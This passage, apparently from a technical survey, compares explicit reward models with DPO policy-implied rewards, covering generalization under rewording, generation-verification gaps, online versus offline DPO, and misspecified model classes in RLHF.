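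$$\sum_i \sigma(-m_i)\, \big\langle e_{y_j^+} - e_{y_j^-},\; e_{y_i^+} - e_{y_i^-} \big\rangle\, \langle h_{x_j}, h_{x_i} \rangle.$$

The first inner product measures how much the answers in two pairs overlap. It is 2 if both prefer "yes" to "no", and 0 if the four tokens are all different. Razin and colleagues' theorem covers the case where it is always 0. When it is 2, the second inner product determines the outcome, and a new prompt benefits from training prompts with similar representations.

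Im and Li prove a guarantee for prompts that fall into $K$ pairs of clusters. Each pair stands for one concept, such as a personality trait, with statements that express it in one cluster and statements that contradict it in the other. All prompts in a cluster have the same preferred and rejected answers. With $Q$ training examples per cluster, tight clusters, and concepts that point in unrelated directions, the error on new prompts is, with high probability, at most

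$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}.$$

This simplified bound is very loose. Even with a single concept, it drops below 1 only when $Q$ exceeds about 5.6 billion, though their appendix has a tighter version. The experiments are more informative about realistic sizes. Im and Li trained all the parameters of Llama-2-7B with DPO on statements from Anthropic's Persona dataset, asking the model whether it would say each one. The reward margin also grew on new statements, though more slowly when training included more personas (from 1 to 16).

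Razin and colleagues also derive the multi-token case and find the same dependence on shared tokens, but they have no guarantee for it. The two theorems are compatible, and together they suggest that a policy-implied reward can work on new prompts as long as the responses are familiar. Razin and colleagues point out that new responses are the more realistic case.

### The Persona experiment

Razin and colleagues also used Persona prompts, but their responses were short phrases and they trained every parameter. They used 80 statements for training and 40 for testing, and wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree. Agreement was always the preferred response, so a reward could rank the responses correctly without depending on the prompt. They then tested the rewards on rewordings of these responses, using four base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and three random seeds.

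Both rewards were 100% accurate on the original responses, on both training and new prompts, as Im and Li's result would suggest for the policy-implied reward. On the reworded responses, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the policy-implied rewards scored 2.2% on training prompts and 1.9% on new ones. Changing the learning rate or $\beta$ made no real difference. The vector $u^*$, computed from the base models before preference training, ranked all the reworded pairs correctly for instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the others, so the representations already separated agreement from disagreement across wordings.

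The theorem gives 50%, and an accuracy of 2% is far below it. The theorem's ties depend on the test responses having no tokens in common with the training responses, which longer responses rarely satisfy. Here the overlap happened to work against the right answer. Two of the four rejected training responses begin with "My", as in "My judgement: no". Both reworded agreements also begin with "My", as in "My response would be certainly". Training lowers the probability of "My" directly after the prompt, and this counts against the reworded agreements. The reworded disagreements begin with "I", as in "I lean toward nope", and no training response begins with that word. (It does appear in the middle of two rejected responses, but in a different context.)

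This overlap probably explains much of the result, along with the negative coefficients for substitute words. There were only two reworded agreements and two reworded disagreements, so the test repeats the same four comparisons across prompts. A reward that follows wording would tend to score close to 0% or 100%. If the reworded agreements had begun with "In my view", like two of the preferred training responses, the result might have been close to 100%. The experiment is good evidence that wording can completely override meaning in a policy-implied reward, but it doesn't show that these rewards generally rank paraphrases backwards.

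### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The larger experiments used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one setting, Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback. GPT-4.1 rewrote the test responses with as little overlap in wording as possible, or translated them into French or Spanish. A manual check of 40 paraphrases found one that changed the meaning. In the other, they trained on 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems from RewardMATH. Both types of reward ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly, so a failure to fit the training data can't explain the differences.

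The table gives ranking accuracy in percent, averaged over the models and test sets. The last column is for a generative reward model, which is given the response followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its reward is the probability of "Yes".

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Policy-implied | Generative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | In distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 | 71.4 |
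| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5 | 60.2 | 66.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| RewardMATH | In distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8 | 51.5 | 91.8 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5 | 51.7 | 56.3 |

After training on chat, the explicit models were more accurate under the token-level shifts, and the policy-implied rewards were more accurate under the domain shifts. But the explicit models' largest lead, 10.6 points, was on in-distribution test responses. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the same mechanism. These responses resemble the training responses in content but are worded differently, so even in-distribution testing involves a mild change of wording.

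If so, deliberate rewording should widen the gap, but paraphrasing left it almost unchanged, at 10.8 points, and translation narrowed it to 2.9 points in French and 5.0 in Spanish. The policy-implied reward was also more accurate on the translations (61.6% and 61.2%) than on the English paraphrases (57.9%), although translation replaces more of the words. Perhaps the translations kept names, numbers and layout that the paraphrases avoided. Either way, token overlap alone doesn't predict the size of the loss. The results support the claim that explicit models are more accurate on every wording tested, but not the stronger claim that they lose less accuracy when the text is reworded.

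The in-distribution gap is also much larger than the 1.7 points Lin and colleagues found on familiar UltraFeedback pairs, perhaps partly because the training sample was small.

The RewardMATH result under token-level shift (here, the mathematics part of RewardBench) is more dramatic, and how the datasets were built helps explain it. According to *AceMath* (2024), both benchmarks take their problems from MATH500. RewardBench pairs a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one from GPT-4. RewardMATH has one correct solution per problem, rewritten by GPT-4, and nine wrong ones from various models.

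RewardMATH covers only 483 problems (*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025), so 1,000 training pairs must reuse many of the correct solutions. Most of the randomly drawn test pairs probably contain a correct solution that also appeared word for word in training. That would make 97% easy to reach for either reward. On RewardBench, the pairs often combined a problem from training, its correct solution in different words, and a wrong solution from GPT-4, which had worded the correct solutions in training. The explicit model still ranked nearly all of these pairs correctly, while the policy-implied reward was close to chance. This comparison tests dependence on wording severely, and isolates it fairly well if the problems overlap as much as they seem to.

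The explicit model's 98.8% doesn't necessarily reflect mathematical understanding, though. The RewardMATH paper suggests that RewardBench may be easy to exploit because its correct solutions consistently have fewer steps than the wrong ones.

### Which part of the reward is responsible?

Besides depending on specific tokens, a policy-implied reward uses a reference policy and the representations of incomplete responses, while a standard explicit model uses neither. Razin and colleagues tested both differences by training two variants on UltraFeedback, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was an explicit model whose linear head takes as input the average of the representations at all positions. The other was a policy-implied reward without a reference policy.

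Neither variant closed the gap. Both explicit models did better on paraphrases and translations than both policy-implied rewards, which did as well or better under domain shift. Reading intermediate positions is therefore not the main problem, although it could still matter for responses whose last word reverses their meaning. Swamy and colleagues did find that their rewards became more accurate on familiar summaries when trained without a reference policy. Both results can be true, since removing the reference policy could help somewhat and still leave most of the gap.

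Like the policy-implied reward, the generative reward model uses the unembedding matrix and a normalized distribution over tokens, but only to predict "Yes" or "No" after the whole response. Under token-level shift, it was about as accurate as the explicit model after training on chat, and far more accurate than the policy-implied reward after training on mathematics. So normalization is not enough to make a reward fragile. The policy-implied reward differs in scoring the response's own tokens. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the generative reward model was trained with a different loss, which raises the probability of "Yes" after preferred responses and "No" after rejected ones.

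### How reliable is the advantage under domain shift?

The analysis of training steps explains why explicit models should do better on new wording and why that advantage should disappear on new subjects. It doesn't explain why policy-implied rewards lead by 10 points on new subjects. That lead comes almost entirely from two of the three test sets.

| Test set, after training on UltraFeedback | Explicit | Policy-implied |
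|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

About three quarters of the lead comes from RewardBench's mathematics problems. The two rewards tied on RewardMATH, which has the same subject and draws on the same collection of problems. The obvious difference between the benchmarks is style. The correct solutions in RewardBench are short and written by people, and the wrong ones are longer and more detailed. An explicit model that learned from chat data to favour detailed answers would often choose the wrong solution. Liu and colleagues found this weakness even in the strongest explicit model on RM-Bench. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, that model was right only 28.4% of the time in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

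It is less clear why the policy-implied reward would avoid this error. Preference training on chat may have lowered the probability of mathematical text in general. The implied reward adds up a term for every token, so longer solutions would then receive lower rewards whether or not they were correct. This is only a guess, and Chen and colleagues saw the opposite in chat, where a policy-implied reward favoured longer responses. But if length or style is responsible for the 22-point lead, we can learn little from it about mathematics as a subject.

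Each test set had only 200 pairs, so a single model's accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points. Razin and colleagues' error margins cover variation between random seeds but not this sampling error. The 22-point lead is far too large to be noise, but the 7.6-point difference on code is less certain. The evidence for the reversal also comes from only one training set. After training on RewardMATH, neither reward learned anything useful about chat, with explicit models averaging 48% on the four chat test sets and policy-implied rewards 46%.

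Other evidence conflicts with this. When Lin and colleagues changed the prompts from Reddit posts to news articles, the policy-implied reward lost more accuracy. That experiment doesn't fit neatly into either of Razin and colleagues' categories, because the summaries change in meaning as well as wording, but the task is still summarization. It also differs from the situation Im and Li analyze, since new articles require new summaries. On *RMGAP*, the DPO policy's accuracy on pairs was between 54% and 56% in every domain, with no sign of an advantage in reasoning.

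The pattern somewhat resembles that of classical generative classifiers, but this is weak evidence for a shared cause. Those classifiers resisted misleading shortcuts in Li and colleagues' experiments but were sometimes more fragile when the surface of the input changed. A preference for long, detailed answers is also a shortcut. However, the one-token derivation shows the fragility arising from a purely discriminative loss, and Li and colleagues attributed the generative classifiers' advantage to having to predict the whole input, a training signal that DPO lacks.

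Code provides the strongest evidence of a real advantage, because the policy-implied reward led there after both kinds of training. After training on mathematics, it scored 74.0% on code, compared with 60.4% for the explicit model. But RewardBench's code problems pair a correct program with a buggy version, so the two responses are nearly identical. Both kinds of reward separated them by less than half a standard deviation, compared with roughly one for most of the other test sets after chat training. For a policy-implied reward, everything before the first difference cancels exactly because the tokens and their contexts are the same, so only the bug and what follows it affect the ranking. RM-Bench, where policy-implied rewards also won, likewise tests for small errors in otherwise similar answers. The advantage may therefore depend on how much the two responses have in common, rather than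 on how far the subject is from the training data.

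## Does the gap arise because generating is harder than judging?

An older explanation is based on the task rather than on how a policy-implied reward depends on wording. Recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one, a property called a *generation-verification gap*. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 conjecture by Dong and colleagues that generating preferred responses, as DPO requires, is harder to learn than judging them. Swamy and colleagues developed this into a hypothesis about why two-stage training produces better policies, and tested it.

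### A simple reward with a complicated policy

Two-stage training usually beats DPO on a fixed set of pairs, even though a reward model can't add any information about what judges prefer. The reward model is computed from the pairs, and by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data never increases the information they contain about their source. Sampling new responses from the policy doesn't add human judgments either. The equivalence theorems also imply that, under ideal conditions, both methods produce the same policy.

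Swamy and colleagues answer that a simple reward may take few preference pairs to learn even when its optimal policy is complicated. Reinforcement learning then finds that policy with more computation but no more judgments. Two-stage training therefore searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches every policy the network can express. In the 2026 version of the paper, they add that they expect the smaller search to require less data.

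They prove part of this. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ be a set of rewards and $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ the policies that are optimal for them. Two-stage training with rewards from $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ returns the policy in $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ that makes the observed preferences most likely. The proof assumes that reinforcement learning reaches its optimum exactly, and that this policy's log-probabilities are themselves a reward in $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$. Direct training would do equally well if it could search only the policies in $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$, but it is unclear how to restrict the search that way without using a reward model.

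The theorem holds for any set of rewards, simple or not, so it doesn't show that networks learn simple rewards faster. Counting candidate functions doesn't show it either, because in classical learning theory the number of examples needed to choose among $M$ candidates grows with $\log M$, and a reward model and a policy built on the same network have about the same number of candidates. Swamy and colleagues instead rely on the observation that large networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple functions. They list several proposed reasons for this tendency without choosing among them.

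### Online and offline DPO on the same preferences

Offline training uses a fixed set of preference pairs, while online training samples new responses from the policy and scores them. Many comparisons of the two also change the optimizer, so Swamy and colleagues used DPO for both.

They first fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts. They then used about 93,000 human preference pairs to train both an offline DPO policy and an explicit reward model. For online DPO, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt in the preference data, and the reward model ranked them. They paired the best summary with the worst for each prompt and ran DPO on these new pairs with the same settings as for offline DPO.

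Online DPO beat offline DPO by about 10 to 12 points of win rate, as judged by GPT-4o. Both runs started from the same supervised policy and took the same number of gradient steps. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and did so more than a second offline pass. None of these runs used new human judgments, so the reward model had learned something from the pairs that the DPO policy had not.

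This improvement could have reflected GPT-4o's preferences, so Swamy and colleagues also computed the training objective, which combines the likelihood of the preference data with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The extra online round improved the objective too.

However, the reward models used ten times the learning rate of the DPO policies and half the batch size. Swamy and colleagues chose the lower rate for DPO because it produced much better policies, so they were comparing two tuned methods rather than two identical training runs.

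### Rival explanations

A policy may learn more from its own responses than from responses it didn't generate. Swamy and colleagues doubt this because the labels on the policy's own responses come from a reward model fitted to the original pairs. But the data processing inequality limits only what an ideal learner could extract from the data, and one pass of gradient descent may extract much less.

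One of their own experiments suggests that the source of the responses does matter. The human preference pairs compare summaries from many sources, so they tested whether reward models are better than policies at using varied data. They built a narrower dataset in which the supervised policy wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o picked the better one. Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy, which counts against the idea that reward models do better only because of varied data. But online DPO from the supervised policy now only matched offline DPO.

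Swamy and colleagues find this match unsurprising because the reward model was just relabelling the same kind of samples. But their hypothesis predicts the same gap wherever the pairs come from, since writing a summary was no easier than before. The gap's disappearance suggests that much of the original 10 to 12 points came from training on responses the policy would not have written itself.

Another possibility is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference policy on responses missing from the data. Earlier work had shown that this happens, but also that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, both methods used the same form of penalty. (When online DPO started from the offline DPO policy, that policy became the new reference, so the result could end up further from the supervised model. The run that started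 from the supervised policy doesn't have this problem.)

Online DPO might also face an easier optimization problem. Extra examples can make a solution easier to find even if they contain no new information, just as filling in a few more cells makes a sudoku easier although the original clues already determine the answer. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding prompts from the supervised dataset, which nearly tripled the online training set but barely changed the win rate. This is fairly weak evidence against the explanation, since the first 93,000 prompts may already have provided whatever benefit there was.

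Finally, explicit reward models might generalize better to unfamiliar responses, but this can't explain the whole gap, because they also predicted familiar preferences better.

### Does judging need a smaller network?

If judging summaries is simple, a small network should be enough for it. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its samples about as well as reward models of the policy's size, and that much larger ones did no better. This fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that writing summaries needs a larger network than judging them. Noise in the human labels could also explain the result, by limiting all the reward models to a similar accuracy.

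*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, from a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that a network needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective than to fit an explicit reward. It attributes DPO's weaker generalization to the difficulty of learning to generate, and its inefficient learning to the large vocabulary, in which most tokens are rare.

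But capacity is unlikely to explain the gaps in the larger studies. Razin and colleagues found a gap although both rewards fitted nearly all the training pairs, and Zhang and colleagues' DPO policy could fit even random labels. Capacity could still matter for smaller networks or much larger datasets.

The workshop paper proposes removing the softmax from the reward and reports that this makes the policy-implied reward more effective. The reward then adds up the network's raw scores for the tokens instead of their log-probabilities. This would change nothing in the one-token example with "yes" and "no", because both answers share a normalizer that already cancels. In longer responses, the normalizers depend on the preceding tokens and don't cancel, so any improvement must come from removing them. The change breaks the link to the optimal policy, since the log-ratio form of the reward depends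 on actual probabilities. It therefore looks more useful for scoring responses than for training a policy to write them.

### Two tasks where the gap should close

The simple-reward hypothesis predicts that online DPO will lose its advantage on tasks where writing a response is no harder than judging one. Swamy and colleagues constructed two such tasks and checked whether a round of online DPO improved an offline DPO policy on each, as it had in all their earlier experiments.

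In the first task, the policy wrote two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. With so few tokens, a policy hardly needs to plan ahead. There were no human preferences for such summaries, so GPT-4o wrote the training pairs and judged them. Online DPO raised the win rate by at most about 1 point. With 6,000 evaluation prompts, each policy's win rate has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so this gain may be noise.

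In the second task, Swamy and colleagues made judging harder by using ROUGE-L both to label the pairs and to evaluate the results. ROUGE-L measures how many of a summary's words appear, in order, in a summary written by a person. A reward model could reproduce this score exactly only by storing the human summary for every prompt, and a policy that stored the same summaries could copy them out. Online DPO did not improve the score. A second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

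Both results agree with a prediction made in advance, and the rival explanations have no such support. But each result has another possible cause. When responses are only two words long, one policy can't be much better than another, however it is trained. And the reward model isn't given the human summary, so it can only roughly estimate the ROUGE-L score of a new response. Online DPO would then fail under any theory in which it needs an accurate reward model. A more decisive test would keep the responses long and the reward easy to learn, and vary only how much planning a good response requires.

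Swamy and colleagues also trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the human preference data, and the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. Under their hypothesis, the gap should vanish with unlimited data, so they conclude that summarization would need far more pairs than the dataset contains. That may be true, but a constant gap provides little support for the hypothesis, because a gap that shrank as data grew would also have been consistent with it. On a different dataset, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) reports that explicit reward learning outperforms DPO's reward as samples become scarcer.

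### Can a policy judge what it cannot write?

Razin and colleagues object to using this account to explain ranking accuracy. They prove that a policy-implied reward can separate all correct answers from all incorrect ones even if the policy almost never writes a correct answer.

Call a reward a *verifier with margin $\delta$* if, for every prompt, it scores each correct response at least $\delta$ above each incorrect one. One policy with such an implied reward is the optimal policy for a reward of $\delta$ on correct responses and 0 on incorrect ones. By the formula from the derivation of DPO, it is

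$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)} \times \begin{cases} e^{\delta/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is correct,} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The implied reward is $\delta - \beta \log Z(x)$ for correct responses and $-\beta \log Z(x)$ for incorrect ones, so the two differ by $\delta$. Since $Z(x)$ is greater than 1, the policy's total probability of a correct response is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference policy's.

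With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.7$, the factor is about 1,100. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new policy finds one about once in a million. The reward ranks every pair correctly, but the policy still almost never generates a correct answer. The factor doesn't depend on prompt length, so if the reference policy's chance of success falls exponentially as problems get longer, the new policy's chance does too.

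A constant factor can still be enormous. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value in Razin and colleagues' experiments, the same margin gives a factor of $e^{70}$, or about $10^{30}$. The policy that started at one in a billion would then be correct practically every time. Nor is there a way to keep the margin and avoid this. In any verifier with margin $\delta$, training must have multiplied the probability of each correct response by at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as much as that of each incorrect one. Adding up over all responses gives

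$$\frac{\pi(\text{correct} \mid x)}{\pi(\text{incorrect} \mid x)} \;\geq\; e^{\delta/\beta}\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{incorrect} \mid x)}.$$

So a policy can judge perfectly and still write poorly only if its reference policy is bad enough at the task, given the margin. This is plausible for hard mathematical problems but less so for summaries, because a supervised model already writes acceptable ones fairly often. If a policy trained from that model had an implied reward that separated good summaries from bad ones by a clear margin everywhere, it would also write good summaries.

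The construction also specifies the probabilities of whole responses, while a network has to produce them token by token. Let $c(y_{<k})$ be the chance that the reference policy, continuing from the partial response $y_{<k}$, ends with a correct response. The constructed policy gives the next token $a$ the probability

$$\pi(a \mid x, y_{<k}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x, y_{<k})\; \frac{1 + (e^{\delta/\beta} - 1)\, c(y_{<k}, a)}{1 + (e^{\delta/\beta} - 1)\, c(y_{<k})}.$$

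Computing this exactly requires knowing how promising every partial response is, and Swamy and colleagues consider that kind of looking ahead hard to learn. When success is very rare and the factor is modest, both fractions stay close to 1 until late in the response, so the policy can mostly copy the reference policy until then. With a larger factor, it has to look ahead from the start. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable distribution exists, but not that a network of limited size can represent it or that training will find it.

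### Hamiltonian cycles

Razin and colleagues tested whether training finds such a policy on a task involving Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to the start. Verifying a proposed cycle only requires checking that each step follows an edge. Finding one is hard for large graphs, unless P = NP.

Each prompt listed the edges of a ten-vertex graph. The preferred response was an ordering of the vertices that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response was one that did not. The researchers trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from Pythia-1B for 15 passes over 1,000 such pairs, using three random seeds.

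| | Explicit | Policy-implied |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Test accuracy | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The policy had one attempt at each training and test graph and never produced a correct cycle. Changing the learning rate, $\beta$, the number of vertices or the density of edges gave similar results. So a policy-implied reward can match an explicit one on a task with a large generation-verification gap, which the simple-reward hypothesis would not predict.

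The difference in test accuracy is too small to support a conclusion, because with 200 test pairs it amounts to fewer than three errors. The pairs may also have been easy to rank. The graphs contained about 17 of the 45 possible edges on average, so a random ordering of the vertices would include about six steps that follow no edge. If the rejected responses were random orderings, either reward could rank the pairs by roughly counting those steps, without checking every step.

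It is also unclear why the policy never wrote a cycle. Each graph contained at least one by design, so a policy that produced random orderings would write one at least once in every 181,440 attempts on average. A verifier trained from that policy with $\beta = 0.01$ and a margin of only 0.15 would write correct cycles about 95% of the time, but the trained policy wrote none. Either its margins were tiny, or the original Pythia model rarely wrote valid orderings, or the trained policy gave high rewards to wrong responses that were not in the test set. The second and third explanations are both plausible, because there is no reason to expect that Pythia could produce the format before training, and DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair. The experiment shows that accurate ranking on a fixed set of pairs doesn't require the ability to generate, but it doesn't show whether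 the reward would also be accurate on the policy's own mistakes.

### How far do the two accounts conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things. Swamy and colleagues mainly explain why one trained policy writes better summaries than another, whereas Razin and colleagues explain why one reward ranks responses more accurately. Razin and colleagues accept that generation-verification gaps may explain the difference between DPO and RLHF policies, but deny that these gaps explain ranking accuracy.

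The accounts do conflict over familiar data. Swamy and colleagues also use their hypothesis to explain why policy-implied rewards predicted held-out human preferences less well, arguing that those rewards have to learn a more complicated function. The Hamiltonian experiment is a counterexample, but it is a single synthetic task on which both rewards were almost perfect, so learning to look ahead could still make a policy-implied reward less accurate on summaries. Comparing the two rewards' accuracy on two-word summaries would test this directly, but Swamy and colleagues report only the policies' win rates.

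For unfamiliar wording, the evidence favours Razin and colleagues' explanation. A one-token answer requires no planning, so writing it should be no harder than judging it, yet they prove that the policy-implied reward can fail completely on new words for such answers. The two rewards trained on RewardMATH were equally accurate there but differed widely in accuracy on RewardBench's differently worded solutions. The problems were about equally hard to solve in both cases, so a generation-verification gap can't explain the difference.

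Swamy and colleagues' results, in turn, are hard to explain by dependence on wording, which Razin and colleagues suggest could also be a reason why DPO policies are worse than RLHF policies. If it were the main reason, online DPO should have helped with two-word summaries too, since new posts call for new words and the explicit reward model should have been better at judging them. It hardly helped. Unless two-word summaries leave too little room for improvement, the quality of the policy and the accuracy of its implied reward probably suffer for partly different reasons.

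## Which reward needs more preference data, and what if the model class is wrong?

Swamy and colleagues expect a policy-implied reward to need more preference pairs than an explicit one, because a policy has to learn a more complicated function. They support this with experiments but do not prove it. Ruizhe Shi, Minhak Song and colleagues prove it for one simple task in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They also work out which method gives the better policy when a network can't represent the true reward or the optimal policy, and find that it isn't always two-stage RLHF.

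### The value of a token

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat each token as a separate decision. In reinforcement learning, a *Q-function* gives the expected future reward of taking a particular action now. They show that a language model's scores for the possible next tokens play this role in DPO, and that its probabilities are a softmax of these values with temperature $\beta$. Shi and colleagues rewrite the result so that the reference policy appears separately. The optimal policy chooses the token in position $t$ with probability

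$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, e^{q^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})/\beta}.$$

For the last token, $q^*$ is the reward of the finished response. For every earlier token, it is

$$q^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\leq t})}\, e^{q^*(s \mid x, y_{\leq t})/\beta}.$$

Applying this backwards from the end gives each token a kind of average of the rewards that the reference policy would go on to reach. The average gives more weight to higher rewards, especially when $\beta$ is small.

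Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1, a wrong one has a reward of 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference policy reaches a correct answer half the time after one opening token and 1% of the time after another, the two tokens have values of 0.93 and 0.54. A reward model doesn't need these values, since it only has to recognize a correct answer. The policy's target also depends on the reference policy's behavior, so a different reference policy would change the target even if the judges' standard stayed the same.

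The implied reward of a whole response is still simple. At the optimum, $\beta$ times each token's log-ratio equals the token's own value minus the value of the token before it, so the intermediate values cancel in the sum. What remains is the reward minus a constant. But a policy can't get all the sums right and the individual tokens wrong, because the probabilities of complete responses determine the probability of every next token. (A policy that only has to rank a limited set of responses can get by with less, as in the Hamiltonian experiment.)

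In principle none of this is a disadvantage, because *From r to Q* establishes a one-to-one correspondence between rewards and Q-functions. It becomes one when the network or the data are limited. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is then more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. They see this as one reason developers can often use a small reward model but not a small policy. One system from 2022, for example, paired a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

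### Who wins when a model class is wrong?

Shi and colleagues first assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, which isolates the effect of the model classes. They judge each policy by the original training objective, the expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class is misspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | Both methods find the optimal policy | DPO is at least as good |
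| Policy class is misspecified | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

The two one-sided results use nearly the same example. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the reference policy chooses each equally often. The restricted class has one adjustable number, $s$. It scores A at $s$, B at $-s$ and C at 0, so it can rank A and B in either order but can never rank both above C.

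Suppose the policy has this restriction and the reward model doesn't. In the preference data, A and B tie, and they beat C equally often. Raising A above C pushes B below it, so DPO fits the data best with $s = 0$ and still chooses C a third of the time. Two-stage RLHF optimizes the true reward, so it can make $s$ very large and choose A almost always. With $\beta = 0.1$, the objective is about 0.89 for RLHF and 0.67 for DPO.

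Now suppose the reward model has the restriction and the policy can be any distribution. The reward model learns the same flat reward, and reinforcement learning against a flat reward returns the reference policy, which scores 0.67. DPO finds the optimal policy, which scores 0.96.

Sampling new pairs from the policy doesn't always fix DPO's failures. In a version of the first example, Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO reaches the same flat solution even when its samples are labeled with the true preferences and the sampling scheme is designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's. This proof shows only that such a case exists, so it doesn't contradict the gains from online DPO that Swamy and colleagues measured.

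When both model classes are misspecified but can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO give the same policy, and online DPO can outperform both. Shi and colleagues show this with three responses whose rewards are 24, 12 and 0, with $\beta = 1$ and the parameter $s$ restricted to the range from −2 to 2. The best response gets a probability of about 59% with offline training and 87% with online training. Comparing the two worse responses pushes $s$ in the wrong direction, but this comparison is rare in online training because the policy seldom generates either of them.

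If one class contains the other, either method can do better. In one of Shi and colleagues' constructions, a larger reward class yields a reward that fits the preferences better but a policy that scores worse, because the policy class can't make good use of that reward. This is an exception to the general principle they suggest, that better reward learning yields a better policy.

### When some comparisons are more common than others

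A misspecified estimator fits the closest reward it can express, where closeness depends on how often each pair appears in the data. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) give an example with three responses in which DPO produces a policy with lower expected reward than the one it started from, even with unlimited data and exact minimization of its loss. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised the expected reward.

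The one-number class above shows how this can happen. Suppose, for illustration, that A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and 2, that $\beta = 1$, and that nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. DPO correctly learns that A is worse than C and lowers A's score, but this raises the score of B, the worst of the three. Expected reward falls from 1 under the reference policy to 0.58.

If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B instead, expected reward rises to 1.12, and if all three pairs are equally common it rises to 1.11. RLHF with the true reward reaches 1.09 in every case. (DPO's slightly higher figures don't make it better here, since they come with a larger KL penalty.)

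So data that covers every response isn't enough. Real preference datasets are rarely balanced, and changing the mix of pairs could change a misspecified policy even if every label stayed correct.

### Testing the cases on GPT-2

Shi and colleagues also tried the four cases on GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. They took prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and safety, and used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and linear head.

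RLHF did better than online DPO when the reward was perfect and the policy was weak. Online DPO did better when the reward was weak, whether the policy was fully trained or also weak. When neither was weak, scaling up the rewards gave RLHF an advantage, which agrees with a theorem that online DPO's objective approximates RLHF's less well when rewards are large.

The results with a weak reward model don't isolate the effect of the model class. That model learned from a fixed dataset, whereas online DPO seems to have received labels from the true reward on newly sampled responses. If so, online DPO had better information as well as a more flexible model class.

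DPO's advantage over a weak reward model may still matter in practice. Shi and colleagues point to the original DPO experiments, in which DPO beat RLHF. They consider the reward model in those experiments relatively weak because it started from GPT-2-large and trained for only three passes.

### A two-token task with a sparse reward

With limited data, the two rewards can differ even if both classes are correct. From here on, $n$ is the number of preference pairs and $d$ is the number of features. (In Ng and Jordan's theorems, $n$ was the number of features.)

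If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the whole response, and the policy weights whole responses by the exponential of such a sum, both methods estimate the same weights and need the same amount of data. Shi and colleagues get a difference by making the policy work token by token. Their responses consist of two tokens, $a$ and $b$. The first token has $d$ features, $\psi(a)$, and the reward is

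$$\frac{r(a,b)}{\beta} = w_{\text{sparse}} \cdot \psi(a) + \big[\psi_1(b) + w_{\text{dense}} \cdot \psi(a)\big].$$

Only $k$ entries of $w_{\text{sparse}}$ are nonzero, while $w_{\text{dense}}$ can involve all $d$ features. The bracketed expression is a single joint feature of the two tokens.

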